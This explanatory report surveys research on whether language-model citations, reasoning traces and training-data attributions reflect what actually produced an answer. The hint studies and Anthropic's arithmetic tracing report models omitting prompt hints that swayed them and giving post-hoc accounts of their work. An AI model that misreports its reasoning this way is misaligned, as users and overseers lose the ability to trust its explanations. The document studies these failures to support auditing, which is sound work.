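van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B for the parts that decide whether to add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. Then they copied internal values from one run into the other, one component at a time, and measured whether the model became more likely to open a bracket for a citation or to end the sentence.

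The researchers found that many components contribute to citation, not just one, and that the process is easier to disrupt than to restore. Corrupting one component in the middle of the network removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, while restoring a single component typically brought back only 10% to 30%.

Whether the model cites a passage depends largely on matching names. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and when the question repeats the name, the model's internal state at that word reflects the match. Copying only that state from one run to the other was enough to restore or prevent the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. The model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than expected.

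This would help explain how a citation could move to a cartoon plot once it contained Heath Ledger's name. But the evidence is still limited. The study covers one small model with one short document at a time, and van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they could not show that the answer and the citation come from separate processes. Their unrelated sentences were also about a different subject from the question. A sentence about Uganda that did not name its capital would have been a harder test of whether the model cites a sentence because it contains a name.

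Once the researchers had found the components, they could change how often the model cited. Strengthening the components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. These changes don't make a model use the documents, so a developer could improve a product's citation statistics this way without making its answers rely more on the sources.

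### Where research agents lose the source

Many professionals now get cited reports from research agents, which search the web and write in stages. A searcher collects and condenses pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The orchestrator may never receive the original pages, so even a citation that correctly identifies the text the orchestrator used can point to a mistaken note.

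Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source systems by comparing each sentence with the material that the agent had received. They distinguish four errors:

- The material does not support the sentence (a hallucination).
- The sentence relies on material that had no citation.
- The sentence relies on cited material but drops the citation.
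- The sentence keeps some of the necessary citations but not all of them.

In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the mistake rate was 3.8% for snippets copied from a single page, 62.0% for the searcher's summaries of several pages, 70.8% for the researcher's notes and 30.9% for the orchestrator. Most of the mistakes seem to start when the system condenses several documents at once, although the researcher also ran on a weaker model than the orchestrator.

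Yet Hirsch and colleagues attribute 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. One reason is that many of the researcher's mistakes never reach the report. Another is the method, which starts from the final report and works backwards until it finds an agent that made an error. If the orchestrator drops a citation from a sentence that the researcher had also got wrong, the method counts only the orchestrator's error. So the figure is a good guide to which agent to fix first, but it probably understates how much bad material the orchestrator receives.

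About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and most of the rest were lost or incomplete citations. In another system, MS-Agent, some citations in the final report pointed to an agent's internal notes instead of a source. A reader can't open those notes, but the developer can, because the system logs what each stage passes to the next. These logs make a research agent easier to trace in one respect than a single model, whose intermediate steps are numbers.

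Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple fixes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without citations. Each raised the share of claims supported by their citations from about 65% to 70%. The standard errors were three to four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but both changes are easy to make and neither reduced the quality of the reports.

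### When support is enough

One could fairly object that a reader only needs the cited passage to support the claim. If the CFPB's comment backs a sentence in the bank's manual, the sentence is sound however the model arrived at it. Similarly, a doctor may remember a dose and look up the guideline afterwards to cite it, and nobody minds as long as the guideline agrees. A reliable guideline confirms a dose whether or not the model read it, so Abbas and colleagues seem wrong to write that a passage lacks "confirmatory power" if it did not produce the claim.

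The objection is right about a statement that somebody has checked, but it is weaker when people check a few citations and trust the rest. Suppose the bank sets up a RAG system to answer staff questions from its manual. An auditor opens fifty citations, finds that all fifty support the answers, and concludes that the system works from the manual. If the system instead writes from its weights and then finds a matching page, it will still pass this audit. But when the bank changes a rule, the system may give the old rule and cite the new page. The auditor could detect this problem beforehand by changing some figures in a copy of the manual and asking the system the same questions using that copy.

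Knowing which passages the model used also helps find the cause of an error. When an answer is wrong, a support check may show only that no passage supports it. The developer still needs to know whether the model ignored all the passages or misread one, which may then need rewriting. Removing passages can help identify the misread one. It can also expose malicious instructions. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid such instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked the instructions as the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

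The same issue arises when a doctor asks a model for a second opinion, even if no document is involved. If the doctor suggests a diagnosis and the model agrees, the agreement supports the diagnosis only if the model would have given it without the suggestion. The doctor can test this by asking again in a new chat and leaving the suggestion out.

Retracted sources are the hardest case. If a journal retracts a drug trial, a hospital may want to know which of its earlier AI-written summaries relied on it. Searching for citations to the trial will miss any summary that used it but cited something else, and will find some that cite it but would have been the same without it. Rerunning each question with the trial removed would show which claims disappear.

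A claim that stays may still depend on the retracted trial, because another retrieved passage may repeat its result. The quicker and safer course for patients is to check whether any evidence other than the trial supports the claim. This check is again about support, but the hospital would not have known to make it if it had only checked that each citation matched its source.

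## Reasoning that a model reports and reasoning that it uses

Like its citations, a model's written reasoning can support an answer without having produced it. Many models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and any chatbot will explain an answer if the user asks. Researchers test whether such text describes what led to the answer by adding something to the prompt that is likely to change the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

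### The hint experiment

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint pointing to one of the options. If the model switched to that option, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so the trace should mention it. The score counts only these cases:

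$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted option where the trace acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning trace as faithful if it identifies the factors that mattered to the answer and correctly describes how they led to it. A faithful trace doesn't have to list every computation, but one that omits a hint that changed the answer clearly fails this standard. For tests with such hints, the paper reports faithfulness scores of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model.

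Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on twelve open models with 498 questions. Of these, 300 came from MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace openly relied on the hint. The scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with almost no relationship to the size of the model. They also varied with the type of hint:

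| What the prompt claimed about the hinted option | Switches | Score from the judge | Score from keywords first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is correct | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt mark it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
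| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The hints that the judge scored lowest are the ones most like a professional's prompts. People often mention what a senior colleague thinks, or continue a chat in which the model has already given an answer.

The last column comes from a second method, which accepted any trace containing a phrase such as "professor said" and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three models. The two methods' results differ most for the professor. A trace can mention the professor and then argue for the professor's option on scientific grounds. Such a trace passes the keyword test, but the judge may reject it. A reader would at least learn from it that the professor's view was in the prompt, but might wrongly conclude that the view made no difference.

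No single percentage describes a model well. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the Anthropic experiment, 74.8% in Young's, and 59% in a third study that Barez and colleagues cite. Young attributes the higher figure of 74.8% to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

Some switches may also happen by chance, and the model then has no influence to acknowledge in its trace. Young's data give a rough idea of how many, from a condition that added no text to the prompt and only moved the wrong option to first place. The models switched to that option in 186 of 5,976 runs. If chance produced as many switches with the earlier-conversation hint, the score for that hint would rise from 35.5% to about 50%. The score for the stolen answer key, which produced over 3,000 switches, would hardly change.

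But wrong hints may also make traces look better than they are in ordinary use. In another study that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The problem persists in newer models, as GPT-5.5's results in the test by Zhou and colleagues showed.

Many users read only the final answer, where the hint is even less likely to appear. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched the trace and the answer separately for words connected with it. The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, and in neither the trace nor the answer in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers.

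The 55.4% is probably too high. The search terms included ordinary words such as "source" and "consistent", which a trace of several thousand tokens may well contain anyway. The prompts also asked only for an answer, not for a list of what had influenced it. Still, a user who can see the trace should check it for her own suggestions before treating the answer as a second opinion.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

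The hint experiment can show that a trace left something out, but not what the model did instead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They built a more readable copy of the model from millions of "features", units that often respond to one recognizable concept, and traced how these features affected one another.

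For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum. Features for adding "something near 36 to something near 60" activated a feature for a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated another for a sum ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced the answer within this longer conversation, they found the same two paths as before and no carrying.

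Lindsey and colleagues say that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right. Nothing in that process required the schoolbook method.

They also tested whether the last-digit feature affects what the model writes. The feature was active when the model had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

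This is good evidence for one kind of sum in one model. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small part of the computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person several hours.

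The explanation of the sum came after the answer, so it could not have affected the answer. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can affect it, and some traces match the model's computation. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found an internal step for the square root of 64, as the written steps implied. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. Barez and colleagues report that in a similar problem, which included a hint that the answer was 4, the model worked backwards and gave an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to that answer.

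### When the written steps matter

A model that can answer without written steps has little need to use them. To test whether a model uses its steps, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct reasoning traces, changed one step (for example, a 2 to a 7), deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the answer was wrong, the model had probably used the altered step.

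With Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, this happened in only 3.9% of cases on school word problems. In nearly all the others, the model still reached the right answer despite the error. On harder arithmetic with several operations, the same kind of change produced a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases, one of the strongest effects in the study. Errors stated in words, such as a wrong result asserted confidently, carried through to the final answer in only 18.6% of cases on the same arithmetic.

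In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in much larger models. They trained small classifiers called probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the trace. They compared the probes with another language model that could read only the trace up to the same point. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probes could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer near the start of the trace, long before the text revealed it.

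They summarized this by comparing how fast the two predictions improved over the trace. The gap between the two rates is zero when each new step improves both predictions equally. DeepSeek-R1's gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the harder GPQA Diamond, where predictions from the text and from the model's internal state improved at nearly the same rate. GPT-OSS-120B's gaps differed less, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

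Predicting an answer early doesn't prove that the model had settled on it, because later steps might still have changed it. But stopping the trace once a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU with similar accuracy, compared with 30% on GPQA Diamond. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It identifies a pattern in the model's internal activity that predicted the answer before the reasoning began. Altering the activity along that pattern changed the answer far more than equally large changes in other directions.

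These results are consistent with the hint experiment. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* suggests treating the trace less as a narrative of the model's reasoning and more as a scratchpad for tasks that require memory or planning. A scratchpad contains the intermediate results that the model needs for later steps. Switching to an option that a professor recommended requires no intermediate results, so the model can do it without writing anything down. A trace may therefore contain the actual working for a long calculation but omit the remark in the prompt that decided a close judgment.

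Professionals can't assume a trace is trustworthy just because they find the question hard, since what matters is how hard it is for the model. A tax calculation that takes an accountant an hour may be easy enough for a current model to do with few written steps. The models in these experiments are also weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so tasks that required written steps in the experiments may not require them now.

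Training may also matter. Jia and Mu found that errors carried through less often in a small model trained specifically to reason. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work in which rewarding only correct answers during training made traces 10 to 14 points less faithful without reducing accuracy.

### What a professional learns by asking why

Suppose an accountant asks a model whether a company should reduce the value of a warehouse in its accounts. Her prompt mentions that the finance director expects no reduction. The model answers that none is necessary. When she asks why, it cites recent sales of similar buildings and a tenant's long lease.

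That reply is a justification, a set of reasons for accepting the answer, and she can assess it without knowing how the model works. She can look up the sales and read the lease. If they match the model's description and nothing important is missing, they support the answer even if the model wrote it to agree with the director. Similarly, the schoolbook method shows that 36 + 59 is 95, although Claude did not use it. A formal proof is the extreme case, because a computer can check every step regardless of how the model found the proof.

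A causal account would identify what made the model give this answer. The director's remark might have been one of the causes, and the accountant can't rule that out by reading the reply. She could ask the model whether the remark influenced it, but its answer would be more generated text. A better test is to ask the original question again in new chats without the remark and compare the answers.

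The accountant can also reverse the question, asking in one chat whether the value should fall and in another whether it should stay the same. If the model says yes to both and argues well each time, its argument for either answer is weak evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions with no planted hints, including cases where a model used different arguments to defend the same answer to contradictory questions.

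For many purposes the justification is enough. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying it from similar training cases but explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation still helps a doctor understand and check the diagnosis, but they add that it may encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors. The risk is greater when a hospital uses the system for hundreds of patients, because the explanation doesn't show which patients differ from the training cases in ways that matter.

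The law sometimes requires the actual reasons for a decision, as in the notice an American lender sends after refusing credit. If a bank let a language model decide and then asked it to explain a refusal, the model might cite a short credit history when the applicant's job title had caused the refusal. The notice would look sensible, but the applicant could spend years building a longer history and still be refused. To find the actual reasons, the bank would need tests that change one fact at a time, or a decision system whose factors it can inspect.

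A trace is still worth reading, because an expert can find mistakes in it. Barez and colleagues give an example of a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the correction. The final answer is right, but the written steps do not lead to it. An engineer who noticed this would know to redo the calculation. She should be more cautious about a trace with no visible mistakes, because a model can also write coherent steps towards an answer it took from a hint.

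### Human experts also misreport their reasons

People are not very good at explaining themselves either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed psychological experiments and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People sometimes did not notice what had influenced them, or noticed it but did not realize that it had affected their response. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour by relying on general ideas about what would be a plausible cause.

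That is very similar to the explanation of the carried 1. Critics disputed how general the finding was, and a reanalysis of one experiment found that people did have some access to their own reasoning. The critics thought it more useful to ask under what conditions people report their reasoning accurately, and researchers who study models now ask the same question. Timing seems to matter for people too. In a later experiment, people who described their thinking after finishing a task forgot or invented a good deal of it.

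It would be unfair to reject a model's explanation merely because it may not describe the process that produced the output. Barez and colleagues reply that people can check a human expert's account against other evidence, such as official documents, and that experts hold licences. This seems right, but questioning an expert works less directly than it may appear. A valuer influenced by a large fee may sincerely deny it under oath. An opposing lawyer cannot observe the influence, so she asks about the size of the fee, the valuer's opinions in earlier cases and his notes from the time. She also tests whether his reasons are sound. Much of this evidence comes from outside his account, as it does with a model.

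Barez and colleagues also argue that training can lead a model to separate its stated reasoning from its computation, whereas people do not normally receive such training. This contrast is less convincing for professionals, who often learn to write reasons that will withstand an appeal. Their third argument is that researchers may inspect a model's internal activity, while nobody may arbitrarily inspect a person's thoughts. Inspection currently helps mostly developers and researchers, and only on short prompts. For an ordinary user, the more practical advantage is that she can ask a model the same question again without the remark she suspects influenced the answer, whereas a witness who knows what the client wanted cannot forget it and value the warehouse again.

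The comparison between chatbots and human experts fails because only the experts can be penalised for a bad explanation. An expert who gives a false reason under oath risks prosecution and the loss of a licence, so he has a motive to check his reasons. When Jeff Hancock's declaration turned out to cite invented articles, a judge could demand an explanation from him and exclude his evidence. A chatbot may also give a different explanation when asked the same question an hour later.

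The accountant who signs the accounts therefore has to justify the warehouse's valuation herself. If an auditor asks why the value did not change, she can use the model's argument, provided she has checked the sales and the lease and is willing to defend the conclusion as her own. If the auditor asks whether the director's wishes affected the model's advice, she will need the original prompt and the answers the model gave when she left out the director's remark.

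## Tracing an output to the model's training data

The accountant could ask again without the director's remark in her prompt, and a lawyer can do the same with a retrieved passage, but neither can remove a document from the text a model learned from, or even see that text for most models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, publishes the training text of its OLMo models. In April 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that highlights the parts of an OLMo answer that appear word for word in that text and shows the documents that contain them. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works. The training text of the largest model the tool covered at launch, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

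### Searching 4.6 trillion tokens for a phrase

OLMoTrace looks for spans, which are runs of consecutive tokens in the answer. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in Ai2's tests, contains about 105,000 spans. Reading the whole training text for each one would take far too long, so Ai2 built an index called a suffix array.

A suffix is everything from one position in a text to its end. A suffix array lists all the suffixes in sorted order. For a training text that consists only of "the cat sat on the mat", the sorted list is:

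- cat sat on the mat
- mat
- on the mat
- sat on the mat
- the cat sat on the mat
- the mat

Suppose the model's answer is "the cat slept", which would go between the last two entries in this list. It shares two words with the entry above and one with the entry below, so the longest match that starts at "the" is "the cat". No other entry can share more, because suffixes that begin with the same words are next to each other in the list. A single lookup therefore finds the longest match from one starting point, and OLMoTrace does a lookup for every token of the answer in parallel.

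Each lookup is fast because the program halves the list at every step, as a person does with a paper dictionary. About 42 steps are enough for 4.6 trillion entries. Ai2 keeps the index on 40 terabytes of solid-state disks, and finding the matches and their documents took 4.46 seconds per answer on average.

Most matching spans are uninteresting because phrases like "in the case of the" appear everywhere. OLMoTrace drops any span that lies inside a longer match, runs past the end of a sentence or breaks a word. It then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each remaining span and keeps the spans with the lowest products. A span of three tokens that each make up 0.001% of the training text has a product of $10^{-15}$, so it ranks ahead of a span of five tokens that each make up 1%, whose product is $10^{-10}$. OLMoTrace keeps an average of 23 spans per answer.

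For each span, the tool fetches up to ten documents, picked at random if there are more. It ranks them with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query is the user's question plus the whole answer. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the results for 98 conversations, after checking that its grades mostly agreed with a person's. GPT-4o rated 63% of the top-ranked documents and 55% of the top five as being on the right topic, so a user who opens a highlighted source will often find the same words in a document about something else.

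### Why a match does not prove cause

Liu and colleagues warn that users should not read the matching documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence for it. In one of their examples, the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and those words appear in at least ten training documents. The model may have learned the date from any of them, or from a page that words it differently and so doesn't match. It might also have written the same sentence if all the matching documents had been missing.

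In another example, OLMo solved a competition problem and wrote out the calculation for the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210. The same line appears in its training data. The model may have copied it, but a model that had learned to do the calculation would write the same thing. "36 + 59 = 95" must also appear in a great deal of text, yet Claude 3.5 Haiku worked that sum out along two internal paths.

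Liu and colleagues still suggest using the tool to check facts, which is consistent with their warning if the user does the checking herself. For most pages collected from the web, OLMoTrace gives the original address, so the user can open the page, see who wrote it and decide whether to believe it. The match only helps her find the page, as a search engine would.

The amount of matching text is also weak evidence of how a model reached a judgment. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace's method to OLMo-2-32B's answers to moral questions in several languages. The answers had little word-for-word overlap with the training data in any language. Of the overlapping tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision, which presumably takes only a few words and so has little room for overlap.

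Exact matching fails when a model copies code but renames its variables, because a new name breaks every long match that contained the old one. This matters to programmers, who may breach a licence if they publish code that a model reproduced from someone else's project. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) uses two steps instead. First, a small model turns the code into a list of numbers and finds the 100 files with the most similar lists. The program then compares short character sequences in the code with those in each file, a method that teachers already use to detect plagiarism. For fragments of at least 60 tokens with renamed variables, the two steps together ranked the correct file up to 5.4% higher than the plagiarism method did alone.

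Gurioli and colleagues tested their system on fragments cut from known files, so every fragment had a correct source file. When a model writes the code, there may be no single source. They say the system finds candidate sources but does not establish that the model memorized any of them. The system also needs access to the training data.

### Retrieving similar passages

A paraphrase can share almost no long phrases with its source, so a search by meaning should find some documents that OLMoTrace misses. The company Guide Labs built such a search into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe dividing the training text into about 11 billion short chunks. A separate model converted each chunk into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.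 The compressed index takes up 808 gigabytes.

To trace an answer, the system averages Steerling's internal activity for each chunk of the answer and converts the result into the same kind of list. It then returns the training chunks whose lists are closest. Suppose the compliance lawyer asked Steerling about loan refusals and got the sentence about four reasons. The search might return a newsletter that says "lenders need not list more than four grounds", even though OLMoTrace would find no long match.

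Madsen and colleagues call this a scalable proxy for influence, not a faithful or causal account. To test its accuracy, they searched for 1,000 chunks taken from the index, and 96.8% of them appeared in the top ten results of their own search. This shows that the compression loses little, but not that the chunks found for a new answer influenced it. A newsletter published after training ended could be just as similar to the lawyer's sentence, but it could not have influenced the model.

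### Estimating the effect of removing a document

Influence functions estimate, without retraining a model, how it would differ if a given document were missing from its training data. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to study how much one observation affects an estimate.

Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimize the average loss over $n$ examples. The loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts the example $z$.

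$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Call the best parameters $\hat\theta$. At that point the gradient $\nabla R$, the slope of the average loss in each direction, is zero. Removing an example $z$ takes its share away from the total, so the new best parameters $\theta'$ satisfy:

$$\nabla R(\theta') - \frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z, \theta') = 0$$

If $\theta'$ is close to $\hat\theta$, two simplifications are reasonable. The slope of the average loss at $\theta'$ is about $H(\theta' - \hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes as the parameters move. And the slope for $z$ is about the same at both points. Substituting these gives:

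$$\theta' - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and is trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, as the loss. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 3, and the curvature is 1. The gradient for the number 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$, so the formula predicts that removing 6 would change the mean by $\frac{1}{3} \times 1 \times (-3) = -1$, from 3 to 2. The true mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

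The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature of all three examples, while only two remain after the removal. For a mean of $n$ numbers, the predicted change is $(n-1)/n$ of the true change, which is two thirds for three numbers and 99.9% for a thousand. This error should hardly matter when removing one document among billions from a language model's training data, but the other approximations cause more trouble.

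A change in parameters means nothing to a user until it becomes a change in the answer. For that, the method multiplies by the gradient of the loss on the answer in question, $q$:

$$L(q, \theta') - L(q, \hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n} \nabla L(q, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

A positive result means that the model would predict $q$ worse without $z$. Suppose the toy model has to predict the number 5. Its gradient is $3 - 5 = -2$, and multiplying by the predicted change of $-1$ gives a rise in loss of 2. The loss actually rises by 4.125, from 2 to 6.125, so the formula gets the direction right but underestimates the rise by about half.

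### Fitting the formula to a large model

In the toy example, $H$ is one number. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it is a table with 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns. That table has 64 billion billion entries, so nobody can store or invert it. Researchers have found several ways to avoid having to do either.

EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and approximates its curvature with two small tables instead of one very large one. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full table would have nearly 17 million rows, while the small ones have 4,096 each. *TRAK* (2023) introduced a method that compresses each gradient by random projection. This mixes the gradient's billions of entries into a few thousand random combinations, which roughly preserves how similar two gradients are. A third method, TracIn, ignores curvature. It multiplies the training example's gradient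 by the output's gradient at several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and adds up the results.

The derivation also assumed that training had reached the bottom of the loss, where the slope is zero. Developers of large models usually stop before that, and the loss may have many low points, so a second training run could end at a different one. In these cases, the formula estimates the effect of a small adjustment to this model, which may differ from the effect of retraining.

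Roger Grosse and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, used EK-FAC in 2023 to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The most influential training passages tended to share an idea with the output in the larger models, but often shared only words with it in the smaller ones. They also found that a passage's estimated influence dropped to nearly zero if it stated the same fact as the prompt and answer but mentioned the two things in the opposite order.

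Tyler Chang and colleagues, mostly at Google, searched an entire training collection of more than 160 billion tokens with a method called TrackStar. They tested it on fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that led a model to state a fact. TrackStar was the best at finding passages that changed the model's predictions, but BM25, a keyword-search method that doesn't use the model, was better at finding passages that stated the fact.

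Documents that state a fact are often not the ones that most influence a model's answer. Chang and colleagues found that some influential passages supported an answer indirectly, by making a name more familiar or a type of answer more likely. For a question about where someone was born, pages about other people with similar names could strengthen the model's guess. Passages that stated the fact and passages that influenced the answer overlapped more in larger models with more training, so the overlap may be greater in current models than in the ones in the study.

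A perfect influence score could lead the compliance lawyer to a page about credit scores that never mentions refusal notices. That page would help a developer find out why the model gives a limit of four, but it would be of little use to the lawyer as a citation.

### Whether the methods agree

Retraining a large model to check each estimate takes too much computation, so researchers have often compared methods by how well they perform at some practical task. However, two methods can perform similarly while picking different documents. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared the methods' document rankings directly. They further trained seven open models on each of five datasets, then used twelve methods to score 1,000 training documents for each combination of model and dataset. The methods fell into four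 families, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, embeddings from other models, and shared words.

A simple predictor used one method's scores for two documents to predict which document another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for word overlap and embeddings. The rankings from gradients and embeddings were almost unrelated.

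Schoenegger and Roth also read some of the documents behind the disagreements. BM25 often matched boilerplate instructions that many training examples share. The other families sometimes grouped examples by behaviour. One group included both refusals of unsafe requests and statements of the model's knowledge cutoff, which have no topic in common. Grouping them in a gradient method may be correct, since both teach a model to say it can't help. The study measured only agreement, so it can't show which family is right.

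Someone who wants to claim that a work did or didn't influence a model could try several attribution methods and report only the one that gives the answer they want. Two experts could bring opposing attributions to court even if each had applied a published method correctly.

### Facts that many documents repeat

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the correct source documents are known. They further trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. No other text contained these facts, so the documents that stated them had to be the source. They then asked the model about each fact and scored every training document. If $N$ documents stated the fact, they counted how many of those were among the $N$ highest-scoring documents.

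With one document per fact, the attribution method TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With fifty differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10% of them. EK-FAC, another attribution method, fell from 70% to 45%. A lower chance score doesn't explain these drops, because with fifty facts a random ranking would score about 2% however many documents each fact had. Adding documents phrased like the question but containing no answer reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero.

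This makes it hard to trace ordinary professional knowledge, such as the rule about loan refusals, which many documents repeat. A useful method would at least identify the group of documents, but these methods become less able to do so as the group grows.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging. A document's score is the average over its tokens, but only a few tokens state the fact. The usual loss also gives those few very little weight, because its gradient for a token contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token. If the model has learned the fact well and assigns the key word a probability of 99%, the factor is 0.01. For an unpredictable word elsewhere in the document, with a probability of 20%, the factor is 0.8. The score therefore mostly reflects words unrelated to the fact.

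Removing this factor and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share found by the simplest gradient method from 1% to 100% in one setting with fifty documents per fact. Across six methods, the average gain was between 35 and 72 percentage points.

They also tested the rankings on real facts by removing the highest-ranked documents, retraining the model and measuring how much its accuracy fell. With the standard loss, removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy by 30%. After both changes, the drop was 46%, the largest in the test, so the new ranking had found documents that mattered more to the model's accuracy. For TRAK, removing the factor increased the drop from 8% to 40%.

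These are large improvements for a simple change, and they suggest that scoring caused some of the earlier failures. But the model's answers were only one token long, and BM25 did well throughout because the invented facts contained unusual words that made them easy to find. Nobody has yet shown a similar gain for a paragraph of legal or medical advice.

### Comparing estimates with retraining

Two studies from 2026 followed training step by step, so they did not have to assume that it had reached the minimum of the loss. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) left one example out of a single training step, ran the remaining steps again and recorded how the loss changed. They then compared the examples' ranking by estimated effect with their ranking by measured effect, using a correlation where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means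 they are unrelated.

Most existing formulas assume that training uses plain gradient descent, which moves each parameter in proportion to its slope. Nearly all developers of language models use AdamW instead, which also keeps a running memory of past slopes. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared the two:

| Model | Learning rate | Correlation, plain formula | Correlation, AdamW formula |
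|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A higher learning rate, which means larger training steps, made the estimates worse because the formula treats a curved path as a series of straight lines. The estimates were also worse when more training steps remained, because the errors add up. Deng and colleagues got nearly perfect rankings for examples used just before the end of training, whatever the learning rate. An author or a court would want to know more than this test measures, because a document's effect includes every step that used it.

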